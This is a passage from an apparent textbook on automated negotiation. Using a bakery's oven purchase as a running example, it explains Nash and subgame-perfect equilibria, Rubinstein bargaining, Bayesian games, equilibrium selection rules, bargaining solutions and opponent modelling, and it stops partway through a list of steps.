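The oven negotiation has two offers that are both Pareto-optimal and individually rational. A price of €9,000 with delivery in one week gives the buyer 7 and the seller 4, and €10,000 with delivery in one week gives them 4 and 8. Each agent gets 3 if there is no agreement. De Jonge proves that, with enough time, every Pareto-optimal and individually rational offer is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium condition does not select one of the two offers.

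The proof takes any such offer as a target and gives both agents a concession strategy that stops there. Each agent first proposes the offer it likes best, then works down its own ranking until it reaches the target, which it repeats from then on. It accepts an offer if and only if it values that offer at least as much as the target.

**These strategies lead to the target.** Every offer that agent 1 proposes before the target is worth at least as much to agent 1 as the target. Because the target is Pareto-optimal, none of these offers can be worth more to agent 2 than the target, so agent 2 rejects them, except any that are worth exactly as much as the target to both agents. The same holds with the roles reversed. Eventually one agent proposes the target and the other accepts.

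**Neither agent can gain by using another strategy.** Agent 1 never proposes or accepts anything it values less than the target, so any agreement agent 2 could reach gives agent 1 at least the target's utility. Because the target is Pareto-optimal, such an agreement gives agent 2 no more than the target does. Without an agreement, agent 2 gets its reservation value, which is also no more than it gets from the target, because the target is individually rational. Agent 2's concession strategy is therefore a best response to agent 1's, and the same argument applies to agent 1.

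The argument assumes a finite number of offers, utilities that do not fall as time passes, and a deadline late enough for one of the agents to reach the target. It also assumes that no other offer ties with the target for both agents, or that both agents propose the target before any such offer. Here are the strategies for the oven's two targets, when the buyer moves first:

| | Target: €9,000, one week | Target: €10,000, one week |
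|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's proposals before the target** | €8,000, one week | €8,000, one week; €9,000, one week; €8,000, four weeks |
| **Buyer accepts** | utility of 7 or more | utility of 4 or more |
| **Seller's proposals before the target** | €10,000, four weeks; €10,000, one week; €9,000, four weeks | €10,000, four weeks |
| **Seller accepts** | utility of 4 or more | utility of 8 or more |
| **Agreement** | on the fourth move, when the seller accepts | on the fifth move, when the buyer accepts |

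The two strategies in each column are best responses to each other, but a strategy from one column may do badly against a strategy from the other. If the buyer holds out for €9,000 and the seller for €10,000, they never agree and each gets 3, although both would gain from either deal. Once an agent has a target, it needs only its own ranking to carry out its strategy, but identifying a Pareto-optimal target requires both agents' utilities.

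The theorem assumes enough time only because the agents concede gradually. If both propose the target immediately and accept nothing worse, they are in equilibrium even when there is a single offer to accept or reject. More rigid strategies can support worse outcomes. Suppose both programs propose only €9,000 with delivery in four weeks, worth 3 to the buyer and 6 to the seller, and reject everything else. Neither side can gain by changing its own program, although both would gain from €10,000 with quick delivery. If each program proposes only its own favourite offer and rejects all others, the talks always fail. This is also an equilibrium, like the one in which both players demand all ten coins.

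Every individually rational offer in this negotiation is therefore an equilibrium outcome, and so is failure to agree. Bargaining solutions are formulas for choosing a single agreement. De Jonge added a section on them to the textbook in April 2026.

### Threats that an agent would not carry out

Some of these equilibria depend on a player planning to do something foolish. This is hard to see in the payoff matrix because, unlike a game tree, it does not show when each decision takes place. Suppose the deadline is near and the seller makes the last offer, either €9,000 or €10,000, both with delivery in one week. The buyer can only accept or reject it.

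- The seller offers €9,000.
  - If the buyer accepts, the seller gets 4 and the buyer 7.
  - If the buyer rejects, both get 3.
- The seller offers €10,000.
  - If the buyer accepts, the seller gets 8 and the buyer 4.
  - If the buyer rejects, both get 3.

The buyer has four plans, because it needs a response to each offer. In the normal form, with the seller choosing the row, the game looks like this:

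| | Accept both | Accept only €9,000 | Accept only €10,000 | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **€9,000** | 4, 7 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **€10,000** | 8, 4 | 3, 3 | 8, 4 | 3, 3 |

This matrix has three pure equilibria. In one, the seller offers €9,000 because the buyer plans to accept only that price. The buyer's plan is a best response because the seller never offers €10,000, so the buyer never has to refuse it. But if the seller did offer €10,000, the buyer would get 4 by accepting and 3 by refusing. The plan to refuse is therefore a non-credible threat, one the player would not want to carry out when the time came.

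Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter kind of equilibrium in 1965 to exclude such threats. A subgame is everything that can happen in a game from a point where the player about to move knows all that has happened so far. A profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach by following these strategies.

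In a finite game where players see every move, backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium by starting with the last decisions and working back. Here the buyer accepts either offer, because 7 and 4 are both more than 3. A seller who expects this offers €10,000. So the only subgame-perfect equilibrium combines an offer of €10,000 with a plan to accept both prices. The third Nash equilibrium has the same outcome, but it is not subgame-perfect because the buyer plans to refuse €9,000, even though accepting would be better.

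Backward induction also gives a definite answer for the full oven negotiation, with all six offers and any number of moves. If the seller makes the last offer, it can get 8 by proposing €10,000 with quick delivery, so at every earlier turn it rejects anything worth less. If the buyer makes the last offer, it can get 7 by proposing €9,000 with quick delivery. The agent that makes the last offer therefore gets the deal it prefers, and adding one turn reverses the result. This depends on both agents knowing who will make the last offer, which they may not know if the deadline is set in clock time.

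A buyer's program can be written so that it cannot back out of a threat at the last minute, but the threat helps the buyer only if the seller can detect it. If the seller could read the buyer's code before choosing an offer, and the code rejected €10,000, the seller's best response would be to offer €9,000, and the buyer would gain. But where teams submit their programs without seeing each other's code, a rule to reject €10,000 in one program cannot affect which program the other team submits. In the small matrix, accepting both prices does as well as accepting only €9,000 if the seller offers €9,000, and better if the seller offers €10,000. A designer who has any doubt about the seller's final offer therefore has no reason to include the rule, unless the seller's program can detect it from earlier behaviour.

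### Rubinstein's unique division

A deadline gives an advantage to whoever makes the last offer. Without a deadline, there is no last offer from which to start backward induction. According to *Principles of Automated Negotiation* (2014), Ingolf Ståhl was the first to analyse the alternating offers protocol, in 1972, for a "pie" with only finitely many possible divisions. Ariel Rubinstein analysed it in 1982 for a pie divisible in any proportion. In *Bargaining and Markets* (1990), Osborne and Rubinstein count this explicit treatment of time among the main developments in bargaining theory during the 1980s.

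In Rubinstein's model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, with no limit on the number of rounds. The only pressure to agree is impatience. Each round of delay multiplies the value player i gets from a share by a discount factor δ_i between 0 and 1, which is higher for more patient players.

Almost any division can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, because each player can threaten to refuse less than its planned share. But there is only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose player 1 always asks for x when it proposes, and player 2 always asks for y. Player 1 will offer player 2 just enough to make it indifferent between accepting now and getting y in the next round, and player 2 will treat player 1 in the same way:

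1 − x = δ_2 y

1 − y = δ_1 x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the share of player 1, who makes the first proposal:

x = (1 − δ_2) / (1 − δ_1 δ_2)

Player 2 accepts immediately and gets 1 − x. If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 1/1.9, or about 53%. If player 2's discount factor falls to 0.8, player 1's share rises to about 71%, because player 2 loses more by waiting. With equal discount factors, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + δ), which approaches one half as the time between offers shrinks.

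The equations show that this division is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Avner Shaked and John Sutton (1984) gave a short proof that it is. Suppose both players have the same discount factor δ. Let M be the most that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the least. A player who rejects an offer proposes next, so waiting is worth at least δm and at most δM to that player. The current proposer therefore gets at most 1 − δm and at least 1 − δM. It follows that M − m is at most δ(M − m), which is possible only if M = m.

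The result depends on the pie being divisible into arbitrarily small shares. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, show why with an example: two players divide $50,000, the interest rate is 10% a year, and each round takes one minute. In Rubinstein's model, a player who expects $25,000 in the next round will accept slightly less now, because waiting costs interest. But the interest on $25,000 for one minute is less than half a cent. If the smallest unit of money is one cent, the proposer cannot make a reduction small enough for the other player to accept. Every division of the $50,000 is then the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

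The same thing happens with the ten coins if both discount factors are above 0.9. Suppose they are 0.95 and the players' strategies give player 2 six coins. If player 1 offers five, player 2 can reject and get six in the next round, which is worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 now. The refusal is therefore credible, and the same argument works for any division of the coins. The players may even take many rounds to agree. Neither departs from this slow path, because play would then switch to an equilibrium in which the player that departed gets nothing.

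The gap between a proposer's highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs is at most g/(1 − δ), where g is the smallest unit. This bound grows as rounds get shorter. With one-day rounds in the $50,000 example, it is about $36.50, so Rubinstein's division is still a good approximation. With one-minute rounds, it is over $50,000, so it rules nothing out. If the length of a round is fixed, the equilibrium payoffs approach Rubinstein's as the unit shrinks to zero.

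Adding a final round, however distant, also changes the result. When discount factors are above 0.9, the player who makes the last proposal can be sure of at least nine of the ten coins in that round, and can therefore reject any smaller share in every earlier round. Van Damme and colleagues point out that a distant final round makes little difference in Rubinstein's model, because its finite versions approach the infinite one as the number of rounds grows. They doubt that either a cent or a minute's interest affects real bargainers, and they criticize Rubinstein's model for including the interest but ignoring the cent, although the two work against each other.

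This criticism is stronger for negotiating programs, which often choose from a fixed list of offers that differ by much more than a cent. In the oven negotiation, waiting carries no penalty until the deadline, so impatience cannot determine which agreement is reached at all.

### Private utilities and types

So far both agents have known the whole table of utilities. To model agents that do not, game theorists use a method Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968. Each player has a type, which includes everything only that player knows, such as its utility function or reservation value. At the start of the game, chance draws the types from a probability distribution that all players know, and each player learns only its own type. Uncertainty about what the other player wants becomes uncertainty about an earlier move by chance. Game theorists call the result a game of incomplete information, or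 a Bayesian game.

A strategy in such a game assigns a plan to every type. Let σ_−i(θ_−i) be the plans that the others use when their types are θ_−i. A plan s_i is a best response for player i of type θ_i if it maximizes

Σ p(θ_−i | θ_i) u_i(s_i, σ_−i(θ_−i); θ_i)

where the sum runs over the others' possible types, and p(θ_−i | θ_i) is the probability that player i assigns to them after learning its own type. A best response is thus a best response to an average over the opponents that the player might be facing. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player uses a best response.

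Suppose the seller makes the last offer for the oven, as before, but does not know whether the bakery has found a good second-hand oven. If it has, its reservation value is 5 instead of 3, so it will accept €9,000, which is worth 7, but refuse €10,000, which is worth 4. Let π be the probability that the bakery has found one.

| Seller's last offer | Seller's utility if the buyer has no good alternative | Seller's utility if it has one | Seller's expected utility |
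|---|---|---|---|
| €9,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| €10,000 | 8 | 3 | 8 − 5π |

The seller's best response is €10,000 if π is below 0.8 and €9,000 if it is above. At π = 0.5, the seller offers €10,000 and expects a payoff of 5.5, but the talks fail half the time. When they fail, the buyer gets 5 and the seller 3, although €9,000 would have given them 7 and 4. This happens because the seller cannot tell which buyers would really refuse, even though neither side has made a mistake or an empty threat.

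One can still write this game as a payoff matrix. Each buyer action assigns one of four plans to each of the buyer's two types, so the buyer has 4² = 16 actions. Each cell contains utilities averaged over the types. An action maximizes the buyer's average utility exactly when it gives a best response for every type that has positive probability.

The seller's calculation uses only the probability that the buyer will reject €10,000, whatever the reason. An agent that could predict its opponent's behaviour directly would not need to know the opponent's utilities, but programs often try to learn an opponent's preferences because these help predict its actions.

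When the talks have several moves, an agent can learn from the offers, and its opponent can take advantage of this. Suppose the buyer moves first and can open in only two ways. It can offer €10,000, which the seller accepts, or €8,000, which the seller rejects before making its last offer. Delivery takes one week in every case, and π is again 0.5. A buyer with a good alternative always opens with €8,000. If only 10% of the other buyers do the same, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a buyer who opens with €8,000 has a good alternative is

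0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

This is above 0.8, so the seller's best response is to lower its price to €9,000. But then every buyer without an alternative could raise its utility from 4 to 7 by opening with €8,000. If they all do so, the opening offer carries no information, the probability returns to 0.5, and the seller insists on €10,000. In equilibrium, at least a quarter of the buyers without an alternative open with €8,000, and the seller insists on €10,000.

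Subgame perfection is little help in such a game because the seller does not know the buyer's type when it chooses its last offer, so no subgame starts at that point. Game theorists use a related concept, sequential equilibrium, which also specifies what each player believes whenever it has to move. Each player's strategy must be optimal given its beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after a move that the strategies exclude, and different assumptions about those beliefs can support different equilibria.

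*A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (Rubinstein, 1985) applies this concept to alternating offers without a deadline. Player 2 is one of two types, and player 1 does not know which. Rubinstein adds further conditions to sequential equilibrium and proves that the outcome is typically unique and depends on player 1's initial belief about player 2's type. The outcome in the oven example also depends on the seller's initial belief. If the seller starts with π = 0.9 instead of 0.5, every buyer, including those with no alternative, can open with €8,000 and get the oven for €9,000.

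In an actual negotiation between programs, the two sides may not know π. Harsanyi's method assumes that both sides know the same starting distribution, but the bakery's programmer may think the manufacturer expects most buyers to have an alternative when it expects few to have one. The bakery's program would then open with €8,000, expecting to pay €9,000, and the manufacturer's would answer with a last offer of €10,000.

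## Which equilibrium to play when there are many

A row player in the Battle of the Sexes can know the whole payoff matrix and still not know where to go, because the best response depends on where the column player goes. The oven negotiation has the same problem on a larger scale, because every individually rational offer is the outcome of some equilibrium. If two programs play strategies from different equilibria, they may never reach a deal. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

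In the Battle of the Sexes, the players cannot solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium by each tossing their own coin. Against a column player who tosses a fair coin, the row player earns 1 on average from the concert and 0.5 from the match, so the row player should ignore its own coin and go to the concert. By the same reasoning, the column player should go to the match, and they never meet. Private coins give an equilibrium here only if their biases are those of the mixed equilibrium. A shared coin would work, but the players would have to agree beforehand to use it. In zero-sum games, the players can choose their equilibrium strategies separately, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

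A game can have thousands of equilibria. *General Social Agents* (2025), which required a single prediction for each of a large set of symmetric two-player games, reports that one game has 10,051 symmetric equilibria and that there is no universally agreed criterion for choosing among equilibria.

### Discarding what is worse for both

If both players prefer one equilibrium to another, neither has a reason to aim for the worse one, and each can see that this is true of the other. This is the argument for discarding the worse one. An equilibrium that every player prefers to all the others is called payoff-dominant, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection.

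The rule often leaves several equilibria. When two players divide ten coins, it rules out the equilibrium in which both demand everything, but the other eleven pure equilibria remain because they differ only in how the coins are split. Both quick-delivery deals for the oven remain for the same reason.

Even where the rule gives a clear answer, players may have good reason not to follow it. Suppose two negotiating programs each either reveal their priorities or hide them, with these payoffs:

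| | Reveal | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveal** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hide** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both pure equilibria are on the diagonal, and both players do better at 9, 9. But a program that reveals its priorities gets nothing if the other hides them, so revealing is a best response only if the other program reveals with probability at least 7/8. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990, about a game with these payoffs, that a promise to reveal does not help. Each player gains if the other reveals, whether it plans to reveal or hide its own priorities, so even a player that intends to hide would make the promise.

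Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion, risk dominance, takes account of this danger. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) gives the calculation for games in which two players have two actions each. For each equilibrium, one multiplies the losses that each player would suffer by being the only one to deviate. Each player would lose 9 − 8 = 1 if both reveal, and 7 − 0 = 7 if both hide. The products are 1 and 49, so hiding is risk-dominant.

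### Respecting symmetry

The argument for preferring symmetric equilibria in symmetric games is that players in identical positions might be expected to reason in the same way and choose the same strategy. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a symmetry as any relabelling of players and actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged. It illustrates the use of symmetries with a game in which two players each choose a colour. Each player gets 12 if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 if they match on red, and nothing if their colours differ.

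The payoffs don't distinguish yellow, blue and green, so a player who respects the symmetry must give all three the same probability. If both players do this using only these three colors, they match a third of the time and get an average payoff of 4. Red is the best symmetric choice because both players can choose it with certainty and get a payoff of 10. A player who started by discarding equilibria that are worse for both players would have eliminated red.

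Requiring symmetry can also lower payoffs. Without red, the same rule limits the players to 4 in a game where they could get 12. Whether the rule helps depends on what players would do without it. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of Chicken, a driver gets 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone, 1 for going straight alone and −10 in a crash. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and averages −0.1 (the paper omits the minus sign). If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium it likes best, both go straight and get −10.

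Players who meet repeatedly can break the symmetry even when they use symmetric strategies. In the colour game, each player can first choose at random among yellow, blue and green. After a mismatch, each keeps its colour or switches to the other player's colour with equal probability. Once they match, they keep that colour. They mismatch in 4/3 rounds on average, so this strategy does better than always choosing red if they play at least eight rounds.

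The argument applies to very few negotiations as it stands, because buyers and sellers usually have different utility functions and one of them moves first. Small differences in payoffs also break the symmetry. If the three colours had payoffs of 11.9, 12 and 12.1, they would no longer be interchangeable. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument by van Damme that the slightest uncertainty about such payoffs may still be enough reason for both players to choose red.

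In the Battle of the Sexes, requiring symmetry conflicts with discarding equilibria that are worse for both players. Swapping both the players and the events leaves the payoffs unchanged, and only the mixed equilibrium respects this symmetry. But both players do worse in the mixed equilibrium than in either pure one, so applying both rules eliminates every equilibrium.

### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often coordinate by using details that a payoff matrix leaves out. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Such a choice is called a focal point. Each person expects the other to notice it and to expect the same of them. In the ten-coin example, five each is an obvious focal point.

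This requires the players to share the relevant associations, and more than one option may stand out. In the oven negotiation, €9,000 is halfway between the extreme prices, but €10,000 with quick delivery has the highest total utility. The halfway price has the practical advantage that both programs can identify it, whereas they cannot identify an equal division of utility when the utilities are private.

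Two programs may also lack the background that people share, although a programmer can supply some of it. If both programs read the possible offers from the same file, the rule "choose the first in the list" would coordinate them perfectly in the colour game. The rule fails if one team writes its program to choose the last offer instead, and choosing the first is no more rational than choosing the last.

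### The Nash bargaining solution

Another approach is to specify what a reasonable agreement would look like, without asking how the players reach it. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers a set S of utility pairs that two people could reach by agreement, and a pair d = (d_1, d_2) that they get without one. S is closed and bounded. It is also convex, because the two can agree to a lottery between any two deals. Four conditions then determine the agreement:

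- **Efficiency.** No available pair is better for both players.
- **Symmetry.** If S and d are the same from both sides, the players get equal utilities.
- **Independence of scale.** Changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options other than the agreement and d does not change the agreement.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It chooses the pair in S that maximizes

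(u_1 − d_1)(u_2 − d_2)

among those that give each player at least d_i. In a negotiation, d_i is agent i's reservation value, so the formula multiplies the two agents' gains from making a deal.

To prove this, Nash sets d at (0, 0) and rescales the utilities so that the pair with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available pair can then have a sum above 2. If one did, some point on the line between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, and by convexity that point would be available too. S therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line u_1 + u_2 = 2. If the whole square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). Going from the square to S removes only other options, so (1, 1) is still the solution.

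In the oven negotiation, both reservation values are 3. With quick delivery, the buyer gains 4 and the seller 1 at €9,000, while the buyer gains 1 and the seller 5 at €10,000. The products are 4 and 5, so the formula selects €10,000 among the six offers. If the agents can use lotteries, the solution is to choose €10,000 with probability 13/24 and €9,000 otherwise, which gives the buyer an average utility of 5.38 and the seller 6.17. A fixed price of about €9,542 would give the same utilities if they changed linearly with price.

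The most disputed condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's axioms with a different set of four, which also has a unique solution. That solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. In the oven negotiation with lotteries, those largest gains are 4.75 for the buyer and 5.5 for the seller, and the solution is equivalent to a price of about €9,486.

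Suppose the manufacturer can no longer offer €10,000 with slow delivery. Nash's solution stays the same because it did not use that offer. But the seller's largest possible gain falls to 5, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's price falls to about €9,449. Whether the price should fall depends on whether an agreement ought to reflect what each side might have obtained.

Negotiating programs often choose from a finite list without lotteries, so the set of available utility pairs is not convex. Zlotkin and Rosenschein still prefer protocols that lead to the largest product of the agents' utilities. Kıbrıs and Sertel (2007), in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*, look for rules for finite lists that use only the agents' rankings, and find that just two satisfy a basic set of properties. Using rankings avoids comparing utility scales, but rankings carry little information. If two agents rank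 two offers in opposite orders, their rankings give no reason to prefer either one.

### Product or sum?

Suppose one offer is worth 1.0 to the first agent and 0.35 to the second, another is worth 0.6 to each, and both reservation values are zero. Nash's formula, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains, narrowly selects the equal offer (0.36 against 0.35), while a rule that maximizes the sum selects the unequal one (1.35 against 1.2).

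If the agents must name the same offer or get nothing, this is a coordination game. An agent that deviates alone from an equilibrium then loses its whole payoff, so risk dominance also compares the products of the payoffs and agrees with Nash's formula. In *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, Dong and Zhang (2026) derive a different rule for such games. They add a term to each player's payoff that favours spreading probability evenly over the actions. At first only this term counts, so the players choose every action equally often. Dong and Zhang then increase the weight on the real payoffs and follow the equilibrium as it changes. With two players, the path leads to the outcome with the largest sum of the square roots of the payoffs, provided there is only one such outcome.

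| Rule | 1.0 and 0.35 | 0.6 and 0.6 | Selected offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.35 | 0.36 | equal |
| Sum of square roots | 1.59 | 1.55 | unequal |
| Sum | 1.35 | 1.20 | unequal |

The rules differ in how much inequality they allow. If the second agent's 0.35 fell, the square-root rule would switch to the equal offer at about 0.30, and the sum rule would switch at 0.2. Dong and Zhang's result describes where one procedure ends, which does not by itself give rational players a reason to follow it. The square-root rule also does not always hold with three players. In one of their examples, the path leads to payoffs of 16, 1 and 1, although three payoffs of 4.41 have a larger sum of square roots.

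Under Nash's own theory, parties who can pay each other should choose the outcome with the largest sum of utilities. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small goods such as a book and a pen. Without money, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 under the solution. If those utilities were amounts of money, they could instead choose the trade with the largest total gain, 18, and use a payment to give each of them 9. Maximizing the sum is harder to defend when no payment is possible, because the agent that gets less is not compensated.

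### Agents that fill both roles

*A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces* (de Jonge, 2023) models how far an agent should concede as a normal-form game, called the concession game. Choosing an agreement then means choosing an equilibrium of that game. In the textbook, de Jonge argues that an agent that plays both roles of a game equally often should choose the equilibrium with the largest sum of the players' payoffs.

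Suppose all agents follow the same selection rule, and it selects an equilibrium worth x to the row player and y to the column player. An agent that plays each role half the time averages (x + y)/2, so it does best under a rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the example above, it averages 0.675 from the unequal offer and 0.6 from the equal one. Switching roles compensates agents without a payment, because what an agent gives up in one role it gains back in the other. All the agents would therefore favour the highest-total rule if they had to choose one before learning their roles.

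This also answers part of the usual objection about utility scales. De Jonge's example has two outcomes worth (10, 20) and (19, 10). Their sums are 30 and 29, so the first is better by that measure. Doubling the first player's utilities changes the outcomes to (20, 20) and (38, 10) (version 0.6 of the textbook misprints these values). The sums are now 40 and 48, so the second is better. The ranking under the square-root rule also reverses, but the product ranks the first outcome higher both before doubling (200 to 190) and after (400 to 380).

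An agent that fills both roles has preferences about gambles over what happens to it in each role, and these preferences fix the relative scale of its utilities in the two roles. Doubling the utilities in only one role would misrepresent those preferences. The agents must still agree on the relative scale. A tournament can ensure this by having every program play both sides of each scenario and scoring each program on its average utility.

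The Battle of the Sexes is a difficult case for the rule. Both pure equilibria have a sum of 3, so de Jonge's published algorithm discards both and returns the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2/3 to each player. But if everyone always went to the row player's favourite event, an agent that filled both roles equally often would average 1.5. The algorithm's answer is also very sensitive to the payoffs. If the concert were worth 2.01 to the row player instead of 2, there would be no tie, and the algorithm would select the equilibrium in which both players go to the concert, for an average of 1.505.

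The payoffs do not distinguish the two pure equilibria, so agents without a shared convention could not coordinate on either. This supports the algorithm, but it is only a weak reason to play the mixed equilibrium. A row player who goes to the concert with probability 1/3 is guaranteed an average payoff of 2/3, whatever the column player does. The equilibrium strategy is to go with probability 2/3, which earns an average of only 1/3 if the column player always goes to the match.

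The equal-roles argument depends heavily on the premise that an agent buys and sells equally often. Suppose the first number in each offer is the buyer's utility and the second is the seller's, and a manufacturer's program only sells. It gets 0.35 from the unequal offer and 0.6 from the equal one. The average of 0.675 is irrelevant to it because it never gets the buyer's 1.0. An agent that sometimes buys will prefer the equal offer if it sells more than about 62% of the time. Most companies that buy ovens do not also sell them, so the argument suits tournaments much better than the bakery and the manufacturer.

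Two programs that follow the same rule can also aim for different offers, because each needs the opponent's utilities to calculate the product or the sum. In the example, if the buyer's program overestimates the seller's 0.35 as 0.37, it will calculate a product of 0.37 for the unequal offer and hold out for that offer. The seller's program, with accurate estimates, will hold out for the equal one. Unless one program concedes before the deadline, both get nothing.

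## Computing a best response to a particular negotiating opponent

A program that can predict its opponent can compute a best response without working out which equilibrium is reasonable. Suppose the manufacturer has used the same negotiating program for years, and the bakery has records of many past negotiations with it. The bakery can treat that program as a fixed rule that gives the probability of each possible reply to any series of offers. The negotiation then becomes an optimization problem for the bakery alone, and the solution is a best response.

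In principle, backward induction solves this problem. But the bakery would need a decision for every possible history, and with six possible offers there are about 60 million different sequences of ten proposals. Programs therefore use simplified descriptions of the opponent.

### Which offers to make, and in what order

Suppose an agent has three possible offers, worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 to it, and gets 0 if the talks fail. The opponent accepts them with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, and each decision is independent of the others. If the agent can make only one proposal, its expected utility is 0.2 from the best offer, 0.35 from the middle one and 0.36 from the lowest, so it should propose 0.4. With two proposals, it should try 0.7 first:

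| First proposal | Second proposal | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.488 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.395 |

The order of two offers matters only if the opponent would accept both. The agent then gets whichever it proposes first, so it should start with the one it prefers.

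Let V be the utility the agent expects if the opponent rejects its current proposal. Proposing an offer worth u, which the opponent accepts with probability a, gives an expected utility of

V + a(u − V)

so the agent should choose the offer with the largest a(u − V). With one proposal left, V is the reservation value, here 0. With two left, V is 0.36 and the best choice is 0.7. With three left, V is 0.53 and the best choice is 1.0, which brings the expected utility to 0.624. The agent therefore starts high and concedes as its proposals run out, even though the opponent's rule never changes. V also helps it decide when to accept. An incoming offer of 0.5 is too low while the agent has two proposals left, but good enough when it has one, unless it expects the opponent to improve the offer later.

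The formula also shows why a better fallback justifies bolder offers. In an example from *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024), Bo has time to suggest one restaurant to a friend. Bo values fast food at 0.3, Italian food at 0.5 and sushi at 0.9, and thinks the friend would agree with probability 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, respectively. Without a fallback, Bo should suggest fast food, for an expected utility of 0.27. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi becomes the best suggestion, with an expected utility of 0.34.

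Their algorithm, MIA-RVelous, plans the whole sequence of proposals for a negotiation with D rounds by adding one offer at a time. At each step it tries every unused offer, sorts each resulting set from highest utility to lowest, and keeps the addition that gives the highest expected utility. In the three-offer example it picks 0.4, then 0.7, then 1.0, and the agent proposes them in the opposite order. Florijn and colleagues state a theorem that this method always finds an optimal sequence. With n possible offers, its running time grows in proportion to n²D, while the number of sequences is n^D. For 1,000 offers and 20 rounds, it takes roughly 20 million steps, compared with 10^60 possible sequences.

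The sequence is optimal given the agent's beliefs. The theorem assumes that the chance of acceptance depends only on the offer, not on the time or on earlier proposals. Suppose instead that the opponent has a secret limit on how much it will give away, and accepts anything within that limit. The agent may still initially assign the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the three offers. But a rejection of 0.7 now suggests a strict limit, so the probability that the opponent will accept 0.4 falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Proposing 0.7 and then 0.4 is still the best plan, but its expected value is 0.51 instead of 0.53.

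The algorithm also never repeats an offer. This makes sense against an opponent with a fixed limit, who would reject the same offer again. If the opponent makes a new decision each time, repeating an offer can be useful. With four proposals, the best sequence would then be 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4.

### Estimating what the opponent wants

Most programs estimate acceptance probabilities by inferring the opponent's utility function from its offers and assuming that the opponent is more likely to accept what it values more. A program cannot estimate these probabilities by counting acceptances within one negotiation, because the first acceptance ends it.

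A Bayesian model starts with a list of possible utility functions and a probability for each. Suppose the bakery's program considers two kinds of oven seller. One cares mostly about price and has the utilities used so far. The other assigns 8 points to four-week delivery and only 0, 1 or 2 to the three prices. The seller opens with €10,000 and four weeks. Both kinds would like this offer best, so the program learns nothing from it. The seller then proposes €10,000 and one week, which is worth 8 points to the first kind and 2 to the second.

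To interpret this offer, the program needs an assumption about how sellers concede. Suppose it expects the second offer's value to the seller to be normally distributed around 8, with a standard deviation of 3. An offer worth 2 is then e^(−2), or about 0.14, times as likely as one worth 8. If the program started by giving both types of seller equal probability, it now gives the price-minded seller a probability of 1/(1 + 0.14), or about 88%.

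Hindriks and Tykhonov developed this approach for negotiation in 2008. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) extends it with a language model that extracts evidence from the opponent's messages. The list of hypotheses grows factorially with the number of issues. There are 3.6 million ways to rank ten issues by importance, so larger negotiations require approximations.

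A frequency model is simpler. It assumes that the opponent likes the values it proposes often and cares most about the issues it rarely changes. After the seller's two offers, the model correctly ranks price above delivery, because only delivery has changed. But if the seller next proposes €9,000 and four weeks, each issue's most common value will have appeared in two of the three offers. A model that relies on these counts will then weight price and delivery equally, although the seller gives price four times the weight of delivery.

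Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, chose a frequency model to estimate the opponent's preferences, citing an analysis in which it performed almost as well as perfect knowledge of them. Some programs don't model the opponent's preferences at all. Williams (2012), in *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments*, found that a program that made thousands of offers in three minutes, chosen at random from those that gave it roughly its target utility, could still reach good agreements.

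### Predicting when the opponent will concede

Knowing what an opponent wants does not reveal how long it will hold out. Williams's program therefore predicts the opponent's concessions and uses them to set its own target. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the time into short windows and record the best offer received in each, measured by the program's own utility.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points. This statistical method gives a predicted value for every future moment and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is.
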